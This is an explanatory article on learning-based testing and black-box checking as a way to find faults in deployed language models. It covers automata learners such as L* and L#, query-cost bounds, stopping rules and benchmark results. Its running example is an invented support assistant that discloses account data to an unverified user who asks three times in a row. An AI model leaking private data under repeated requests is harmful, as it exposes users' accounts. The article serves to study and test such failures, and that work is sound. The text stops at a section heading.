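# Learning-Based Testing of Language Models and the Limits of Its Coverage

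## What learning-based testing is

Learning-based testing is a method for finding faults in a system whose inner workings the tester cannot see. The tester sends inputs to the system and records its outputs. One program builds a small model of the system from these records, and another checks the model against a requirement. When the model turns out not to match the system, the first program uses the mismatch to build a better model, and the cycle repeats. Some authors call it black-box checking.

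Engineers have used learning-based testing mostly on network protocols and embedded controllers. Some faults in these systems appear only after one particular sequence of inputs, and *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that random tests can easily miss them.

A deployed language model raises a similar problem. A bank that rents an assistant through an interface sees only the text going in and out, and the disclosure it fears may come on the fourth turn of a conversation that nobody thought to try. The system under test, which is whatever the tester probes, here includes the language model and its prompt, filters and tools. No test campaign can cover every conversation, so a tester's conclusions about untested conversations depend on the model learned from the tests and the assumptions behind it.

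### A support assistant with one fault

An invented customer-support assistant, much simpler than any real one, accepts three inputs: V (the user verifies their identity), A (the user asks for account data) and R (the user starts over). These form its input alphabet, the finite set of inputs that the tester may send. The assistant can output "ok", "refuse" or "data", where "data" means that it discloses the account data. It must not disclose data before V, and R cancels any earlier verification. However, because of a fault, it discloses the data to an unverified user who sends A three times in a row.

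Each cell of the table gives the output and the next state.

| State | V | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0: unverified, 0 refusals | ok, go to Ver | refuse, go to U1 | ok, stay in U0 |
| U1: unverified, 1 refusal | ok, go to Ver | refuse, go to U2 | ok, go to U0 |
| U2: unverified, 2 refusals | ok, go to Ver | data, go to U0 | ok, go to U0 |
| Ver: verified | ok, stay in Ver | data, stay in Ver | ok, go to U0 |

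The assistant starts in U0. On the input sequence AAA, it answers refuse, refuse, data, and the refusal count returns to 0. AAA violates the requirement because no V came before the data.

This table is a Mealy machine, a finite-state model in which each input, in each state, gives one output and leads to one next state. It consists of an input alphabet *I*, an output alphabet *O*, a finite set of states *Q* with a starting state *q*₀, a function δ: *Q* × *I* → *Q* for the next state and a function λ: *Q* × *I* → *O* for the output. With four states and three inputs, the table has twelve cells. A tester who knew all twelve could work out the assistant's response to an input sequence of any length, so a finite number of tests can support a claim about infinitely many untested sequences.

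The tester never sees the row labels, so from outside, a state is a class of input histories. Two histories *u* and *v* belong to the same class exactly when, for every continuation *w*, the system gives the same outputs on *w* after *u* as after *v*. Leucker's *Learning Meets Verification* gives the version for machines that only accept or reject, called Nerode's right congruence. A finite-state machine can reproduce a behaviour exactly when the number of such classes is finite.

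In the assistant, the continuation AA separates all four states. It gives refuse, refuse from the start; refuse, data after one A; data, refuse after two; and data, data after V. A single A is not enough, because it gives data both after V and after AA. The histories R, VR and AAA all lead to U0, so nothing the tester sends later will distinguish them from a fresh start.

A specification is a formal statement that sorts input and output sequences into allowed and forbidden ones. The assistant's specification needs two states, locked and unlocked. V unlocks, R locks, and the output "data" is allowed only in the unlocked state. This is a safety property, which means that a finite run is enough to show a violation. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) also covers requirements on endless behaviour, such as that every request eventually receives an answer. Pellen and colleagues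 left such requirements out of their experiments because the 1999 procedure is sound for them only if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states.

The failure region is the set of input sequences on which the system violates the specification. Of the 27 sequences of length three, only AAA is in it. The longer sequences RAAA and VRAAA are also in the region, but VAAA is not. Every extension of a sequence in the region is in the region too.

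### How the loop runs

Pellen and colleagues draw the method as a set of tools around the system under test, with a dispatcher that selects which tool runs next. Every exchange with the system passes through an adapter, which turns each abstract symbol into a real input and the real output back into a symbol. For the support assistant, the adapter might send A as "What is the balance on my account?" and would then have to classify the reply as "refuse" or "data".

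The learner runs first. It sends membership queries, each a single input sequence run from a fresh start, and records the outputs. From these it builds a hypothesis, its current model of the system. Suppose it has tried every sequence of one or two inputs on the assistant, and a few longer ones that begin with V. The assistant refused A at the start, refused the second A in AA, and returned data for A after V. No query so far distinguishes the history A from the empty history, so the learner proposes a machine with only two states, unverified and verified, in which A is always refused before V.

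Next, the model checker searches the hypothesis for a path that the specification forbids. Pellen and colleagues do this by combining the hypothesis with an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden sequences. Any sequence the combined machine accepts is a predicted violation. The search requires no queries to the real system, and its computing time grows linearly with the size of the combined machine.

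A predicted violation is only a prediction, so the dispatcher runs that sequence on the real system. If the real outputs match, the tester has found a genuine fault, along with the inputs that reproduce it. If they differ, the alarm was false, but the sequence is still useful. It is a counterexample, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the system give different outputs, and the learner uses it to correct the hypothesis. (Much of the literature also calls the predicted violation itself a counterexample.)

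For the assistant, the model checker finds no violation because the two-state hypothesis satisfies the specification, even though the hypothesis is wrong. The next step is the equivalence query, which checks whether the hypothesis matches the system on every input sequence. No tester can check this directly on a real system, so a conformance tester approximates the query by sending more sequences and comparing the outputs with the hypothesis. If one of those sequences is AAA, the assistant refuses twice and then returns data, while the hypothesis predicts three refusals. This mismatch gives the learner a counterexample. If no test includes a third consecutive A from an unverified user, the campaign ends with a clean result despite the fault.

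Pellen and colleagues add a runtime monitor to the 1999 design. The monitor checks the outputs of every query against the specification. In the example, it would report AAA before the learner had revised anything.

The loop stops when all the conformance tests pass, but researchers differ on what the tester may then report. Leucker, who does mention strong restrictions, says the system has been proved correct. In the loop that Pellen and colleagues describe, the tester reports only that no evidence of a violation was found. The difference comes mostly from whether the tester is assumed to know an upper limit on the number of states. Peled and colleagues make this assumption, and their procedure keeps testing until it has ruled out every different machine up to that limit. Pellen and colleagues consider such a limit typically unrealistic for a black box. They suggest that the main purpose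 of the method may be to find faults quickly, with the learned model as a means to that end.

### Where the method came from

Peled and colleagues trace the study of black-box machines to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on experiments with sequential machines. Moore asked how to work out an unknown machine's full transition diagram from its responses, and how to check whether an unknown machine matches a design the tester already has. In the modern loop, the learner works on the first problem and the conformance tester works on the second.

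The link between testing and inference came later, from people who wanted to know when a set of tests is good enough. In 1982 Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin examined two senses in which test data might show that a program is correct. In the first, as Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) explain it, the tester has an executable specification and uses input-output examples as evidence that the program is equivalent to it. In the second, the data only have to distinguish the program from a known set of alternatives.

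Weyuker (1983), in *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference*, proposed a more demanding standard, under which a test set is adequate if one can infer the program's general behaviour from the tests alone. Her proof of concept inferred LISP programs from input and output data. Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, illustrate the appeal of the idea with a short program that sorts people by body mass index but mistakenly ends the "normal" category at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one for each category, exercise every branch and every path in the code but miss the fault. The tests fail Weyuker's standard because nobody could infer from five examples how height and weight determine the category.

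But her idea stayed mostly theoretical. Fraser and Walkinshaw say this is because it required the inferred model to be exact, which is generally infeasible, and because it rated test sets only as adequate or inadequate.

Exact inference of finite-state machines became practical with Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The paper treats learning as a game in which a learner puts membership and equivalence queries to a teacher who knows the machine, and it gives an algorithm for the learner, L\*. According to *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026), researchers still express their learning algorithms in terms of this game.

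Learning is much easier when the learner can choose its queries. A passive learner works from a fixed set of recorded runs, and Leucker notes that finding a smallest machine that fits them is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. L\* is an active learner, which chooses its own queries, and their number grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the longest counterexample.

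Real systems do not come with a teacher, so Peled and colleagues replaced the teacher's answers with experiments on the system. They had in mind a customer who must run acceptance tests without access to the design, a position close to that of a company renting a language model. They answered equivalence queries with a model checker followed by an older conformance-testing algorithm. They also checked every intermediate hypothesis against the requirement, because a fault may show up long before the learned model is complete. According to Pellen and colleagues, most later applications have run the model checker only at the end.

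The phrase "learning-based testing" comes from Karl Meinke. *Learning-Based Testing for Procedural and Reactive Systems* (Meinke, 2015) dates the approach to a 2004 conference paper and also calls it "model based testing without a model". In this version, the loop starts with an empty hypothesis and runs the model checker on it immediately. The most promising predicted violation becomes the next test, and the loop uses ordinary learning and equivalence queries only when the model checker predicts no violation. Meinke describes the method as a search heuristic and does not limit it to finite-state machines; for numerical programs, the learned model consists of piecewise polynomials.

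Meinke rejected neural networks as the learned model, partly because they are unsuited to symbolic model checking and partly because they need far more data than slow tests can supply. When a language model is tested, the neural network is instead the system under test, and the learner has to find a finite-state description of it that a model checker can handle.

### What the method takes for granted

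Peled and colleagues concede that a system whose structure is completely hidden cannot be checked effectively. They therefore assume that the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, knows the input alphabet and can always reset the system to a single initial state. They also assume that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs from the same state always give the same result. The method also needs a formal specification. How much of the method's guarantee carries over to a deployed language model depends on how many of these conditions hold.

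The method has mostly been demonstrated on small systems. In the six groups of benchmarks that Pellen and colleagues used, the average number of states ranges from about 8 for Bluetooth devices to about 433 for industrial controllers. A language model with a limited context window can distinguish only finitely many histories, but still far more than a learner could list. Peled and colleagues suggest a way around this, which is that a large system may be equivalent to a much smaller machine with respect to one property. The limit should then reflect the system's logical complexity with respect to that property. In the invented assistant, disclosure depends only on whether the user has verified and how many refusals came before. Whether disclosure in a real assistant depends on only these two things is an empirical question.

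The condition that answers be repeatable is harder to meet. Deployed language models commonly draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same conversation can end in a refusal one time and a disclosure the next. If the assistant disclosed data on AAA one time in ten, the cell for A in state U2 would have no correct entry, and a learner that received nine refusals would reasonably fill in "refuse".

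Resetting the system seems easier, since a tester can open a new conversation, but that does not fully reset a system that keeps a memory across conversations or has changed something through its tools, such as a customer record. Fortz and colleagues list systems that testers cannot reset, and systems that run in noisy environments, among the open problems for automata learning in general.

Users write free text, and the small alphabet of V, A and R exists only because the adapter picks certain sentences to stand for each symbol. A real assistant might refuse one wording of A and grant another. A single symbol would then cover two behaviours, and a campaign that used only the first wording would miss the second behaviour.

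The requirement in the example is easy to formalise if account data can be recognised in a free-text reply. This is done by a judge, a human or automatic procedure that labels each output as acceptable or as a failure. If the judge misses a disclosure, the learner records a refusal and cannot distinguish the judge's error from the assistant's actual behaviour. By contrast, a requirement such as "Do not give harmful advice" has no obvious two-state automaton, and a model checker cannot use it until someone has decided which outputs count as harmful.

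## How the learner builds a model and what it costs

If answers are repeatable, resets work, the alphabet is fixed and the judge makes no mistakes, researchers can say exactly how a learner builds a Mealy machine from recorded answers and how many queries it needs at most. The invented support assistant meets all these conditions.

### Telling states apart

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L# ("L sharp"), a learner that stores all its observations in a single tree. The root represents the system before any input. Each branch records an input and the output that followed, so each node stands for one input history.

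Two histories are apart if the tree records that the same continuation produced different outputs after each. In a deterministic system, histories that are apart must lead to different states. Histories that are not yet apart may lead to the same state, or to different states that no test has yet distinguished.

The learner keeps a basis, a set of histories that are all apart from one another, so each one represents a different state. Around it lies the frontier, which consists of the histories that extend a basis history by one input and are not in the basis themselves. At each step the learner applies one of four rules:

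1. If a frontier history is apart from every basis history, it leads to a new state, and the learner moves it into the basis. This takes no query.
2. If the learner has not yet tried some input after a basis history, it tries it.
3. If a frontier history could still match two basis histories, the learner takes a continuation that separates those two and sends it after the frontier history. The answer must differ from at least one of the two recorded answers, so it rules out at least one match.
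4. If every frontier history has exactly one match left, the learner treats each as the same state as its match. This gives a complete machine, which the learner submits as its hypothesis.

A counterexample to the hypothesis means the learner matched some frontier history to the wrong state. The learner finds that history, strikes out its last match and returns to the first rule.

### The run on the support assistant

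The learner in the introduction had already tried every sequence of two inputs, so it could start with a two-state hypothesis. L# needs one extra round to reach that hypothesis when it starts from an empty tree. The table shows a full run, starting with only the empty history in the basis.

| Round | New queries | Hypothesis | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V, A, R | 1 state: A is always refused | VA |
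| 2 | VV, VR, AA, RA, VVA, VAA, VRA | 2 states: unverified and verified | AAA |
| 3 | AV, AR, RAA, VRAA, AVA, ARAA | 3 states: two refusals count as verification | AAAA |
| 4 | AAV, AAR, VVAA, VAAA, AVAA, AAVAA, AARAA, AAAAA | 4 states: correct | none |

In round 1, nothing distinguishes V, A or R from the empty history, so the learner proposes a hypothesis with a single state. The counterexample VA returns data where the hypothesis predicts a refusal. This distinguishes V from the empty history, so the learner adds V to the basis.

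In round 2 the learner sends A after each frontier history. It gets a refusal after A, R and VR, and data after VV and VA. The result is the two-state machine from the introduction, which wrongly predicts that the assistant refuses an unverified user forever.

After the counterexample AAA, the tree records different outputs for the continuation AA after the history A and after the empty history, so the two histories are apart. A is also apart from V, because after V the assistant discloses data at once. The learner has therefore found state U1 without another query.

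The third hypothesis wrongly treats two refusals as verifying the user. After two refusals the next A returns data, just as it does for a verified user, and no query so far separates the two situations. A model checker would correctly report AAA as a violation, but the hypothesis also predicts that a fourth A returns data, and the real assistant refuses it. The counterexample AAAA reveals U2, and the learner completes the machine with eight more queries.

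The run takes 24 membership queries and three counterexamples, not counting the tests that a conformance tester runs to find those counterexamples. The first 10 queries are enough to reveal the fault, and the other 14 complete the model.

### How L\* and TTT differ

Angluin's L\* stores its observations in a table. The rows are input histories, the columns are continuations, and each cell holds the system's response. The learner treats histories with identical rows as the same state. It may propose a hypothesis once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every one-input extension of a listed history has the same row as some listed history, and consistent if histories with equal rows still have equal rows after any one input is added to both.

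L\* fills in every cell of its table, including cells that cannot help tell states apart. It also adds every prefix of a counterexample as a new row. In *LBT for Procedural and Reactive Systems*, Meinke runs L\* on a three-state machine. After one counterexample, the table has nine rows and three columns, and two of its four main rows describe the same state.

Later learners removed much of this waste. According to Fortz and colleagues, Rivest and Schapire cut the additions to one row per counterexample, and Kearns and Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Each inner node holds a continuation, and each leaf is a state. To place a new history, the learner sends the continuation at the top, follows the branch for the answer it gets, and repeats until it reaches a leaf. For the support assistant, a tree with AA as its only inner node would sort any history into one of the four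 states with one query.

TTT refines this design by adding two trees. One stores a single route to each state, and the other stores the continuations compactly. L# has the same worst-case growth in queries as TTT but works directly on the record of observations.

In practice the differences between learners are modest. Vaandrager and colleagues compared four learners on models of network protocols and bank cards, with up to 66 states and 13 inputs, and repeated each experiment 100 times. During learning, L\* with Rivest and Schapire's improvement sent the most input symbols, and plain L# did no better than TTT. A version of L# that chooses each input based on the last output was among the learners that sent the fewest symbols on every model. With equivalence queries included, all the learners had similar totals, probably because testing the hypotheses took far more symbols than building them.

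### Where the query bound comes from

Let *n* be the number of states of the system, |*I*| the number of inputs and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. The basis starts with one history, every counterexample adds at least one more, and the basis can never hold more than *n*. The learner therefore needs at most *n* − 1 counterexamples. The number of membership queries is of the order

|*I*|*n*² + *n* log *m*.

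The first term comes from identifying transitions. The machine's table has |*I*|*n* cells, and the learner must observe the output for each one. It must also identify the state each cell leads to, which can mean ruling out up to *n* − 1 wrong candidates. In the worst case each query rules out only one candidate, which gives about |*I*|*n* × *n* queries.

The second term comes from analysing counterexamples. A long counterexample shows that the hypothesis is wrong but not where. Suppose the conformance tester had refuted the two-state hypothesis with eight Rs followed by AAA. L# cuts the sequence roughly in half, replaces the first part with the shortest known route to the state that the hypothesis predicts there, and checks whether the discrepancy remains. Here it would send RRRAAA, then RAAA, then AAA, and these three queries would trace the error to the history A. Halving takes about log₂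 *m* queries for each counterexample, and there are fewer than *n* counterexamples.

For the original L\*, Meinke's slides give a bound of order *m*|*I*|*n*², which grows in proportion to the counterexample length *m*. With 20 inputs (|*I*|), 30 states (*n*) and counterexamples of length 30, the bound is 540,000, against about 18,000 for the leading term of L#. In *How to handle long counterexamples*, Kruger calls it a major open question whether every learner's complexity must depend on *m*.

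Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, worked out the constants for L# and checked the proof in Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The total, including equivalence queries, is at most

(|*I*| + 1) · *n*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1.

For the support assistant, with three inputs, four states and a longest counterexample of four inputs, the limit is 91 queries. The run above used 28, including four equivalence queries. Wissmann's bound holds even if the learner sees only the last output of each sequence. A tester who pays people to judge replies could therefore have them judge only the final reply in each conversation without raising the query limit.

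These bounds count an equivalence query as a single step and assume that the teacher always answers a wrong hypothesis with a counterexample. They no longer hold if the teacher answers only "no". Wissmann proves that in this case no learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries, even if it can ask as many membership queries as it likes.

The proof uses systems that, like a combination lock, accept exactly one sequence of inputs and reject everything else. If the sequence has ten inputs, with three possible inputs at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates, yet a machine with only 12 states can describe any of these systems. A membership query answered "no" eliminates at most one candidate, and a wrong hypothesis that accepts one particular sequence eliminates only that sequence. In the worst case, the learner has to try almost every candidate, and each extra input in the secret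 sequence triples the number of candidates while adding only one state to the machine.

A learner with only membership queries is even worse off, because it cannot check whether it has finished. The polynomial bound therefore depends on counterexamples, and it excludes the work a conformance tester does to find them.

### What the queries cost

With 20 inputs, the leading term |*I*|*n*² gives 18,000 queries for a machine with 30 states and 320 million for one with 4,000. At an illustrative one cent per query, learning the smaller machine costs $180 and the larger one $3.2 million. Leaving out the constants makes little difference. With counterexamples of up to 100 inputs, Wissmann's exact formula gives 19,748 queries for the smaller machine.

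A query is a whole conversation from a fresh start, so the one-cent price has to cover every turn and the judge's work. At ten cents per query, the totals would be $1,800 and $32 million. Time can matter as much as money, since 320 million one-second conversations, run one after another, would take about ten years. Repeating each query to account for random answers would multiply all these figures.

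Doubling the number of inputs doubles the number of queries the learner needs, while doubling the number of states quadruples it. A tester can therefore save more queries by wording the requirement so that it depends on fewer distinctions than by trimming the list of inputs.

Actual runs usually cost much less than the worst case. On their benchmarks, Vaandrager and colleagues needed between |*I*|*n* and 4|*I*|*n* membership queries, because one to four queries were usually enough to identify where a transition led. The run on the support assistant was within this range, at 24 queries for 12 cells. At one to four queries per transition, the machine with 30 states would take 600 to 2,400 queries and cost $6 to $24.

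At the same rate, learning the machine with 4,000 states would cost $800 to $3,200, but this estimate extrapolates from models with at most 66 states. The researchers' prototype handled machines with hundreds of states but failed on an industrial model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, whose observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

These sums exclude the conformance tests that check the hypotheses. Vaandrager and colleagues cite an industrial study of 202 software components at the chip-equipment maker ASML, in which engineers learned models of 134 within the time allowed. Checking the hypotheses was the main bottleneck. For a language model too, $180 is better read as the price of building the hypotheses than of the whole campaign.

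### What convergence means

L\* makes many queries before it produces a hypothesis, but a tester who wants to run a model checker early and often would prefer a new hypothesis after every few tests. Meinke and colleagues built learners for this way of working. *IDS* (Sindhu and Meinke, 2012) defines an incremental learner as one that produces a sequence of hypotheses *H*₀, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, reuses earlier work to build each new one, and finitely converges to the system. Finite convergence means that, for some number *N*, every hypothesis *H*ₙ with *n* ≥ *N* behaves exactly like the system. The idea goes back to Gold's 1967 work on learning in the limit.

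Their learner, IDS, works on machines that accept or reject each input sequence. It reads sequences one at a time, from a model checker, a random generator or any other source, and adds its own queries to determine which sequences lead to the same state. Sindhu and Meinke prove that IDS ends with the smallest correct machine if the sequences it has read include a live complete set. Such a set has at least one sequence leading to each state from which the system can still reach acceptance. The proof also assumes that the system is a finite deterministic machine and that every answer is correct.

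This assumption replaces the equivalence query. For the support assistant, the set would have to include a sequence that ends just after two refusals, such as AA. A tester who knew about this state could easily supply such a sequence, but the purpose of the testing is to find unknown states. The theorem gives no way to tell from the answers whether the set is already live complete.

In tests on randomly generated machines with 5 to 50 states, the number of sequences IDS had to read grew roughly linearly with the number of states, while the number of queries IDS itself added grew roughly with the square of the number of states.

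Sindhu (2020), in *An Efficient Model Inference Algorithm for Learning-based Testing of Reactive Systems*, proves a similar result for IKL, the learner inside Meinke and Sindhu's testing tool LBTest. IKL handles systems that output several yes-or-no values. It learns a separate machine for each value and then combines them, so a tester can restrict learning to the values that appear in the requirement. The combined machine is correct if the input sequences contain a live complete set for each separate machine.

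Meinke also developed merging learners, which begin by treating histories as different and merge them as they go, whereas L\*, L#, IDS and IKL begin with few states and split them when they find a difference. *CGE* (Meinke, 2010) introduced a learner for Mealy machines that represents them as sets of rewriting rules. *Learning-Based Testing for Reactive Systems Using Term Rewriting Technology* (Meinke and Niu, 2011) applied it to finite-state machines whose inputs and outputs are structured data.

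Meinke and Niu describe this learning as efficient and polynomial in time. Vaandrager and colleagues say that Meinke's merging learners need exponentially many queries in the worst case, though they acknowledge his reports of better performance in testing. These claims conflict unless the two groups measure problem size differently. A tester who pays for each query would be wise to budget for the exponential figure.

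These convergence results guarantee that a number *N* exists under the stated assumptions, but they do not give its value, so a tester cannot use them to decide when to stop. After any finite set of tests, some larger machine matches every recorded answer but differs on an untested sequence. For example, a tester who never makes more than nine consecutive requests cannot distinguish a safe assistant from one that leaks data on the tenth.

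Wissmann illustrates the problem with a number-guessing game in which the other player replies "too low" to every guess. After guesses of 10, 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the guesser cannot tell whether the other player is cheating or has honestly picked 10¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1.

One shortcut is to stop learning when the hypothesis has not changed for a while. Sindhu tried this on models of an 8-state cruise controller and a 38-state elevator, using ten requirements in total. Because these were controlled experiments, he could compare each hypothesis with the true machine and see when learning had really converged.

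Stopping after one or two unchanged comparisons was premature in all ten cases. Waiting for ten unchanged comparisons worked in two cases, both with the smaller cruise controller. Waiting for fifty worked every time but usually added about fifty unnecessary rounds. In one experiment, learning had converged at hypothesis 18 but continued until hypothesis 68 under this rule.

The right waiting time depends on how hard the remaining differences are to find, which the tester does not know. Suppose the assistant leaked only on ten consecutive As, and the tester sent random sequences of ten inputs. Each sequence would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of exposing the leak, and fifty sequences would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance. The hypothesis would almost certainly stay the same for all fifty rounds, and the tester would stop without finding the leak.

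## Finding failures before the model is complete

A tester can find failures during learning, even without being able to tell when it has converged. One input sequence on which the system does something forbidden is enough to prove a violation. The tester has to be able to derive that sequence from the learned model, but the model can be wrong about almost everything else.

Peled and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a certain error signal never appears. If the signal appears during testing, the tester has no reason to work out the rest of the machine. They therefore consider learning the full model first wasteful in many cases, although they concede that the worst case may require it.

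### How a wrong model finds a real fault

In the run on the support assistant, the third hypothesis was still wrong about what follows two refusals, but a model checker could already find AAA in it, and a replay would confirm the fault. Finding the fault this way takes 16 membership queries, not counting conformance tests. A tester who checked only the finished model would need 24 and would also have to wait for the conformance tests on the last hypothesis. With a runtime monitor, 10 queries would be enough.

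A replay can also show that the model is wrong. Suppose a learner had guessed that R leaves a verified user verified. Its model would predict that the assistant returns data after VRA, which the specification forbids. When the learner replays VRA, the real assistant refuses. This false alarm takes one query and shows that V and VR lead to different states. Such false alarms make the learner add detail to the model where the requirement depends on it.

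Peled and colleagues also show that finding a fault can be much faster than ruling one out. Suppose a system has *n* states and the tester assumes it has at most *b*. If there is a fault, the worst-case running time of their procedure grows roughly as *n*³|*I*|ⁿ. The growth is exponential because an early hypothesis may look safe and take many conformance tests to refute. If there is no fault, the procedure must also rule out larger machines with up to *b* states, which adds a term of order *n*³|*I*|ᵇ⁻ⁿ⁺¹.

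The assistant has three inputs and four states, so the exponential factor in the first term is 3⁴ = 81. If the tester assumes a limit of 20 states, the factor in the second term is 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. Setting the limit too high means a clean result requires far more testing, but it barely affects the search for a fault that exists.

### How much earlier the failures appear

Pellen and colleagues measured the benefit on 77 models of eight Bluetooth devices, six servers for the remote-login protocol SSH, 33 clients and servers for the encryption protocol DTLS, and 30 controllers from ASML. The controller models come from RERS 2019, a competition for verification tools. Each model came with one or more safety properties, and the researchers counted 310 violations.

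The loop was run on each model with 50 random seeds. The baseline used the same learner and conformance tester but checked the properties only on the final model.

The loop found violations in 65 models, and the baseline learned 32 of these completely. The 32 models contain 118 violations, which the loop found after 4,047 queries on average, compared with 251,733 for the baseline. At an illustrative price of one cent per query, those averages would cost about $40 and $2,500. The ratio of the loop's queries to the baseline's, averaged over the violations, was 3%.

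An earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), counts the learner's queries and the conformance tests separately. On average, the loop needed 27.2% of the queries but only 1.9% of the tests. Most of the saving therefore comes from running fewer conformance tests before the failure appears.

The saving may be larger in practice. The researchers had the true models, so they could stop the baseline as soon as its hypothesis was correct. A tester without the true model would not know when that happened and would keep testing.

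However, the 3% figure covers only models small enough to learn. Across all 304 violations the loop found, the average was 274,860 queries, or about $2,750 at the same price. In the earlier version, the averages for individual systems ranged from a few hundred queries to more than 1.6 million.

The large models provide the best evidence that a partial model is enough to find failures. One ASML controller has 3,966 states, and the researchers could not learn it completely. Hypotheses with an average of 14 states were enough to show that it violates 5 of its 17 properties. Across all the violations, the hypothesis had an average of 17 states when the loop found the failure.

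The loop found 96% of the violations in the ASML controllers, but this figure appears to pool the 50 repetitions. On average, a single repetition found 278 of all 310 violations. Since all the misses were in the ASML controllers, it found only about 82% of the violations there, which is the figure a tester who runs one campaign should expect.

Pellen and colleagues cite earlier but thinner evidence from Meinke and Sindhu. In a single elevator system, the loop found faults in 0.003% to 7% of the time needed to learn the full model. The newer results mostly fall in a similar range, although they are measured in queries instead of time. The highest figure was 53% of the baseline's queries, for a violation in a DTLS server.

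The runtime monitor reduced the number of queries by a further 21% on average, but occasionally increased it by up to 25%. An increase can occur because, once the monitor reports a violation, the loop stops checking that property and no longer gets the false alarms that would have improved the hypothesis.

Pellen and colleagues also compared the loop with model-based testing, which in their version generated random tests from the specification and recorded which sequences it had tried, but learned no model of the system. They chose 48 violations that the loop could find with moderate effort and allowed model-based testing ten times as many tests as the loop had needed queries. The loop found all 48 in every repetition. Model-based testing found 32, but only 17 of those in every repetition.

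For those 32 violations, the loop needed an average of 216 queries, while model-based testing needed an average of 1,358 tests. These averages don't show the difference between shallow and deep faults. When the researchers calculated the ratio of queries to tests separately for each violation, it averaged about nine, evidently because random tests reach some shallow faults very quickly.

The loop needed fewer individual inputs for each of the 32 violations, with an average of 1,212 compared with 127,137. Each input is a turn in a conversation, so the number of inputs is probably the better guide to how much work the testing takes.

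The main figures changed little between the two versions of the study:

| Measure | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed, as a share of the baseline | 3.4% | 3% |
| Violations found in the ASML controllers | 94% | 96% |
| Average states in hypotheses for the 3,966-state controller | 29 | 14 |
| Loop queries against model-based tests | 260 against 1,498 | 216 against 1,358 |
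| Queries saved by the runtime monitor | 5% | 21% |

Some of the differences have clear causes. The 2025 monitor covered only the learner's queries, while the 2026 monitor also covered the conformance tests. The researchers also changed the set of violations for the comparison with model-based testing.

### Whether the savings carry over to language models

All 77 models are finite-state machines by construction. Researchers had already learned the protocol models from real implementations, and the competition organisers had generated the controllers' code from finite-state machines. A system that no learning algorithm could model would not be in the collection, and a deployed language model may be such a system. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of learning-based testing, lists other studies of similar systems, including truck control units, Android apps and messaging protocols.

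The 3,966-state controller is a partial answer to this objection, because it suggests that the total number of states matters less than the number of distinctions a learner must make to reach a fault. But nobody has shown that faults in language models can be reached with so few distinctions. A learner could also use its queries on differences between replies that are irrelevant to the requirement.

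The benchmarks also contain unusually many faults. The average ASML controller violates about 6 of its 14 properties, which the competition organisers generated automatically. A carefully tested assistant might violate only one requirement, and only rarely.

When the system satisfies a requirement, early checking saves almost no queries. On 43 models that satisfied at least one property and that the baseline could learn completely, the loop needed 99% as many queries as the baseline to finish. If the search finishes without finding a violation, what a tester can conclude depends on the conformance tests.

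The benchmarks have at most about 200 inputs, but an assistant accepts any text. They also come with formal properties and give the same answer every time. If an assistant's answers vary at random, a single replay can miss a real failure, and the learner would treat the failure as a false alarm.

Checking every hypothesis is still a sensible default for language models, because model checking took only 9% of the computing time in these experiments. But a tester should not plan on 3% of the queries being enough for a language model.

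### Learning the failure region

A confirmed violation is a single sequence, and the tester will want to know which others fail. In *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description*, Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) learn an automaton that describes the failing tests.

For the support assistant, this automaton would have the assistant's four states plus a fifth, "failed", where it stays whatever the input. An A in state U2 leads to "failed". The automaton classifies every input sequence as failing or passing, including sequences nobody has tried.

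In a larger system, an exact description of the failing tests is often too complicated to be useful. Yaacov and colleagues give the example of an online shop that crashes when a user adds a certain product twice and then removes it. Every valid test must also start a session and log in, so an exact automaton has to include these rules too.

They therefore define a failure explanation as an automaton that accepts every failing test and rejects every passing one, but may either accept or reject sequences that the system cannot execute. This lets the explanation leave out the login rules and keep only the pattern "add, add, remove", with any other steps in between.

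To find such an explanation, a version of L\* first learns an automaton with three labels: "fail", "pass" and "don't care". A second algorithm then looks for a small automaton that agrees with the "fail" and "pass" labels. This algorithm is fast but does not guarantee the smallest automaton.

The researchers tried this on 27 of the ASML controllers, each with one known failure. The explanations had 2 to 9 states, while the exact automata had 7 to 37. For one controller, the known failing sequence had 15 inputs and the exact automaton had 37 states, but the explanation had only 4 states.

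A fault may also occur before its effects appear. In another version of the shop, adding and removing a product causes a wrong error message, but only at checkout. Yaacov and colleagues let a second kind of explanation accept tests that still pass but are bound to fail later, so it can point to the removal step. When they delayed each failure by three steps, these explanations were often exactly three states smaller. They think engineers could manage without this reduction.

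A tester could use an explanation to generate more failing conversations, or to check that a repair fixes the whole pattern instead of one transcript. The tester would still have to replay the predicted failures, because Yaacov and colleagues check their automata with random tests, which can miss errors. They also acknowledge that real faults often depend on counting or on data in ways that no finite automaton can describe exactly.

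Their method assumes that a failed test stays failed however it continues, which is true of every safety property.

The choice of inputs is a more serious limitation. The researchers limited the alphabets to between 10 and 25 inputs, and in larger systems they removed inputs that seemed irrelevant to the known failure. An explanation learned this way cannot show that a removed input also triggers the failure. Someone testing a language model would have to make a similar choice from everything a user might say.

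### Ending queries at an error

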